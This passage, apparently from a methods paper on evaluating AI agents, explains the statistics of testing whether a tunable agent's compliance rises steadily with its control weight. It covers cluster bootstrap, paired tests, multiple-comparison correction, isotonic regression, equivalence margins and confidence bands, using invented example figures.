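If ρ is 0.3 and each task has ten runs, the factor is 3.7. Telling 1% from 2% then takes about 8,600 runs per setting instead of 2,300. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by 10% on another.

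*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. A 95% interval with half its proper width contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

A cluster bootstrap handles this problem by resampling whole tasks:

1. Draw tasks at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
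2. For each drawn task, include all its runs at every setting.
3. Recalculate the curve and the differences between settings.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

Resampling individual runs instead of whole tasks would treat ten attempts at one bug as ten different bugs, and several wordings of one stop request as separate requests. If the tasks come from a few code repositories, the repository is the right unit to resample, but there may be too few of them. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the bootstrap understates the error when there are few sources, and that benchmarks often draw on only 2 to 10. Adding repositories then helps more than adding tasks from the same ones.

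Random-number settings can also make runs that look independent correlated. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared seven agents with themselves, so that every difference was noise. The variance was 1.7 times what independent cases would produce when all test cases in a run shared one seed, and 0.9 times when each case had a separate key. Running one setting of the software agent twice, as if it were two settings, would be an easy check for this problem.

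### How noise creates reversals

Suppose an agent's true compliance rises from 40% to 90% over 11 settings, five points at a time. With 100 independent runs per setting, measured compliance will fall, on average, at about two of the ten steps. With 1,000 runs per setting, the expected number of falls is less than 0.1.

The largest reversal in a sweep is especially sensitive to noise because it is the worst of many comparisons. If an agent complies 80% of the time at all 11 settings, and each setting is tested with 100 runs, the highest and lowest results are about 13 points apart on average. In half of such sweeps the highest result comes before the lowest, so the curve appears to reverse by that much. An evaluator should therefore report the largest reversal with its uncertainty, and repeat the two settings involved on new tasks before concluding that the reversal is real.

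### Why the best-looking points are too good

Noise also makes the non-dominated results look better than they are, because a result that is high by chance on either objective is more likely to stay on the front. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of finishing each task and a 70% chance of complying in each run, whatever its setting. Its true hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), is 0.49. An evaluator tests it at five settings, with 100 ordinary tasks and 100 separate compliance runs at each. On average, 2.3 of the five results will be non-dominated, so the agent will often seem to offer several compromises. The expected hypervolume of the measured results is about 0.56, which is 15% too high, and with 11 settings it is about 0.59.

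*Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) shows the same effect in a small simulation. As the noise increased, a standard score improved from 12.7 to 7.1, where lower is better. But when simulated users picked the options that looked best to them, the true quality of their choices got slightly worse, from 13.0 to 13.4.

The solution is to choose points on one set of tasks and score them on another. For each control weight, an evaluator can find the setting with the best weighted sum on the first set, then record that setting's result on the second. For the agent that ignores its setting, choosing and scoring on the same data at equal weights gives an average of about 0.74, while using separate data gives the correct 0.70. Calculating the hypervolume on the second set helps less, because lucky results among the chosen points again inflate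 it.

*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) addresses that problem by calculating two hypervolumes on the second set. The optimistic one drops any chosen point that another chosen point now dominates. The pessimistic one keeps these points and drops those that dominate them. In a test on classifiers with randomly chosen configurations, increasing the number of configurations from 200 to 500 raised the hypervolume on the selection data from 0.643 to 0.656. On new data, the optimistic figure rose from 0.627 to 0.638, but the pessimistic one fell from 0.606 to 0.572. A user who picked a point from the larger search could therefore have done worse.

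Another reason to keep a tunable policy's dominated points is that testing for monotonicity requires the results at every setting. In the software agent's first sweep, the result at 0.5 was dominated, so a plot of only the non-dominated results would have left out the one reversal.

### Comparing settings on the same tasks

Testing two settings on the same tasks removes much of the noise, because a task that is hard at one setting is usually hard at the other. Suppose an evaluator runs the software agent once at each setting on 500 tasks, with these invented results:

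| | Complied at 0.5 | Violated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complied at 0.25 | 340 | 35 |
| Violated at 0.25 | 10 | 115 |

Compliance is again 75% and 70%. If we treat the two results as coming from separate sets of tasks, the difference has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the five-point fall is not significant (p = 0.08). But only 45 tasks had different outcomes at the two settings, and 35 of those got worse. The paired standard error is 1.3 points, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

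Pairing can reduce the number of tasks needed only so far when violations are rare. If the violation rates are 1% at the safer setting and 2% at the other, pairing helps most when every task with a violation at the safer setting also has one at the other. Even then, the evaluator needs about 780 tasks, compared with 2,300 without pairing.

When two settings are tested on the same tasks, much of the remaining noise may come from random outputs, so repeating each task becomes more useful. Wang used 500 programming tasks to compare two models trained from the same starting point. The part of the standard error that came from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the part from random outputs. Two neighbouring settings of one policy may be at least as similar as those models, but Wang measured only correct answers, and the result could be different for compliance.

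*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* added artificial security improvements of known size to one agent's results and found that repeated runs made them much easier to detect. With six runs on each side, a test detected a two-point improvement in 74.5% of trials, compared with 12.8% for a paired test with one run on each side. These figures come from a single pool of 12 runs, so they are only illustrative.

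### Correcting for many comparisons

Eleven settings have ten neighbouring pairs. If an evaluator tests each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% when the tests are independent and no real differences exist. Holm's procedure keeps this chance at 5% or less. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to every pair, including those the user might not have reported. Because the first threshold is stricter, the evaluator needs more runs to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2%, about 3,900 per setting.

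Testing only neighbours can miss a slow decline made up of falls that are each too small to detect. Comparing all 55 pairs solves this but requires a stricter correction. *Testing convex hypotheses on the mean of a Gaussian vector* develops another option, which is to compare the averages of groups of consecutive results.

### Fitting a non-decreasing curve

Isotonic regression tests the whole curve at once by finding the non-decreasing curve closest to the results. As *Monotonic Nonparametric Dose Response Model* (2019) explains, the method moves from left to right and replaces neighbouring values that are out of order with their average. If that average is lower than the value before it, the method averages all three. The software agent's results of 60, 75, 70, 88 and 97 become 60, 72.5, 72.5, 88 and 97.

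The distance between the measured and fitted curves shows how strongly the data contradict monotonicity. Here the squared distance is 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5. To judge whether this is large, the evaluator can simulate many sweeps of an agent whose true rates equal the fitted curve, and fit each one the same way. About a quarter of these sweeps have a squared distance of at least 12.5, so the original sweep is weak evidence of a reversal. If the original runs share tasks, the simulated runs must share them in the same way.

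The method produces a non-decreasing curve from any data, so the fitted curve is not evidence of monotonicity. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (Oron and Flournoy, 2017) modifies the method to avoid flat stretches in the curve, because researchers who study drug doses usually assume that a larger dose has a larger effect, but for a tunable policy a flat stretch may be real.

### Showing that no reversal is larger than δ

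None of these tests can prove that a curve is monotone. They check for reversals, which a small or noisy sweep can easily miss. An evaluator who wants to make a positive claim should choose the largest tolerable fall in compliance, δ, and try to show that every fall is smaller than δ.

The null hypothesis is then that compliance falls by δ or more between some setting and a higher one. For every pair of settings, not just neighbours, the evaluator calculates a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the fall. A pair passes if its limit is below δ, and the evaluator can reject the null hypothesis if every pair passes. No correction for multiple comparisons is needed, because if compliance truly falls by δ or more between one pair of settings, that pair has at most a 5% chance of passing, whatever happens with the others.

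Pairs of settings pass with little data where the curve rises steeply, but need much more where it is flat. The table shows how many independent runs per setting are needed for one pair with equal true rates to have an 80% chance of passing.

| Violation rate at both settings | δ = 5 points | δ = 2 points | δ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 790 | 4,900 | 19,800 |
| 5% | 240 | 1,500 | 5,900 |

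If several pairs are flat, they need more runs to have an 80% chance of all passing. Pairing the tasks reduces the number of runs needed, but a strict margin can still take too many runs to show. In the experiment with artificial security improvements, a margin test with a stronger guarantee didn't confirm any effect of up to 10 points for the same agent.

The evaluator should choose δ before the sweep, because afterwards they can always pick a value that the agent passes. The choice should be based on the operator's needs. One extra violation per 100 runs may be too many near a production database, while five may be acceptable for a prototype.

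The null hypothesis also has to include curves that rise and then fall. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Monotonicity in asset returns*, developed a widely applicable test for financial data. According to R Documentation's *Testing the monotonic relationship in asset returns*, its null hypothesis is that no step rises, and its alternative is that every step rises. A curve with both rises and falls fits neither hypothesis. Romano and Wolf showed that, for such a curve, the test can have a high probability of wrongly finding a strictly increasing relation.

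For example, suppose an evaluator uses the smallest step as the test statistic and sets the threshold by simulating a flat curve with five settings. All four steps rise in only 1 of 120 simulated sweeps, so the 5% threshold is below zero. A measured curve with one small fall can then pass as strictly increasing.

### Bands around the whole curve

A plot usually shows a separate 95% interval at each setting. If the errors at 11 settings are independent, all 11 intervals contain their true values only about 57% of the time. A simultaneous band has a 95% chance of containing all of them. The simplest way to construct one is to give each interval a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/11, which makes the intervals about 45% wider.

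A bootstrap can often give a narrower band when the settings share tasks. In each resample, the evaluator divides the error at every setting by its standard error and records the largest value. The 95th percentile of these values replaces the usual 1.96. The band also gives a rough test for reversals. If the band's upper end at one setting is never δ or more above its lower end at any higher setting, the curve has no reversal of δ or more. This test is cautious because it doesn't use the paired differences.

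*Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) puts confidence intervals around the tradeoff curve of a single tunable classifier. The classifier takes a penalty weight λ as an input and balances accuracy against unfairness, such as a difference between two groups' approval rates. The paper computes the intervals from a calibration set held out from training.

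For the classifier at a given λ, they calculate a lower limit *L* on accuracy and an upper limit *U* on unfairness, each with 97.5% confidence, so both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence. When both hold, the lowest achievable unfairness at accuracy *L* is no higher than *U*, because this classifier has accuracy of at least *L* and unfairness of at most *U*. The argument doesn't depend on how well training went, though a badly trained classifier gives a loose limit.

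A lower limit on the best achievable unfairness is harder to find, because a better classifier might exist. Taufiq and colleagues subtract an allowance for the gap between their classifier and the best one. They estimate this gap by training a few ordinary models at random values of λ and taking the most that any of them beats the tunable model by. With two extra models, this changed the lower limit for only 2 of the 12 curves. They also prove that the gap shrinks as training data grows, but only for a model that exactly solves the training problem.

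The upper limit applies fairly directly to agents. Suppose the software agent finishes 70% of 1,000 independent tasks and commits violations in 2% of another 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the methods they use, gives a margin of 4.3 points, so the agent finishes at least 65.7% of tasks and commits violations in at most 6.3%. An exact binomial calculation is much tighter when violations are rare, and here it gives an upper limit of about 3.1%. Both calculations assume that the test tasks resemble the operator's tasks.

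The lower limit applies less well here. Training extra agents takes a lot of compute, and two random weights could easily miss the settings where the tunable agent is furthest from the best.

The guarantee also applies to only one setting at a time. Extending it to all 11 settings in the sweep would raise the Hoeffding margin modestly, from 4.3 to 5.5 points. But the intervals would still describe the best achievable tradeoff, which is monotone by definition. To learn whether λ works as a control, an evaluator would have to compute intervals for the classifier's own results at each λ and compare them.

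Some later work on language models uses similar ideas. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) gives a separate interval at each point on curves of accuracy against reasoning length. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies a model that answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. The method chooses the threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate among the questions the model answers. A developer could choose a default control weight for the software agent in a similar way, but a guarantee at the default wouldn't cover what happens after the operator turns the weight up.
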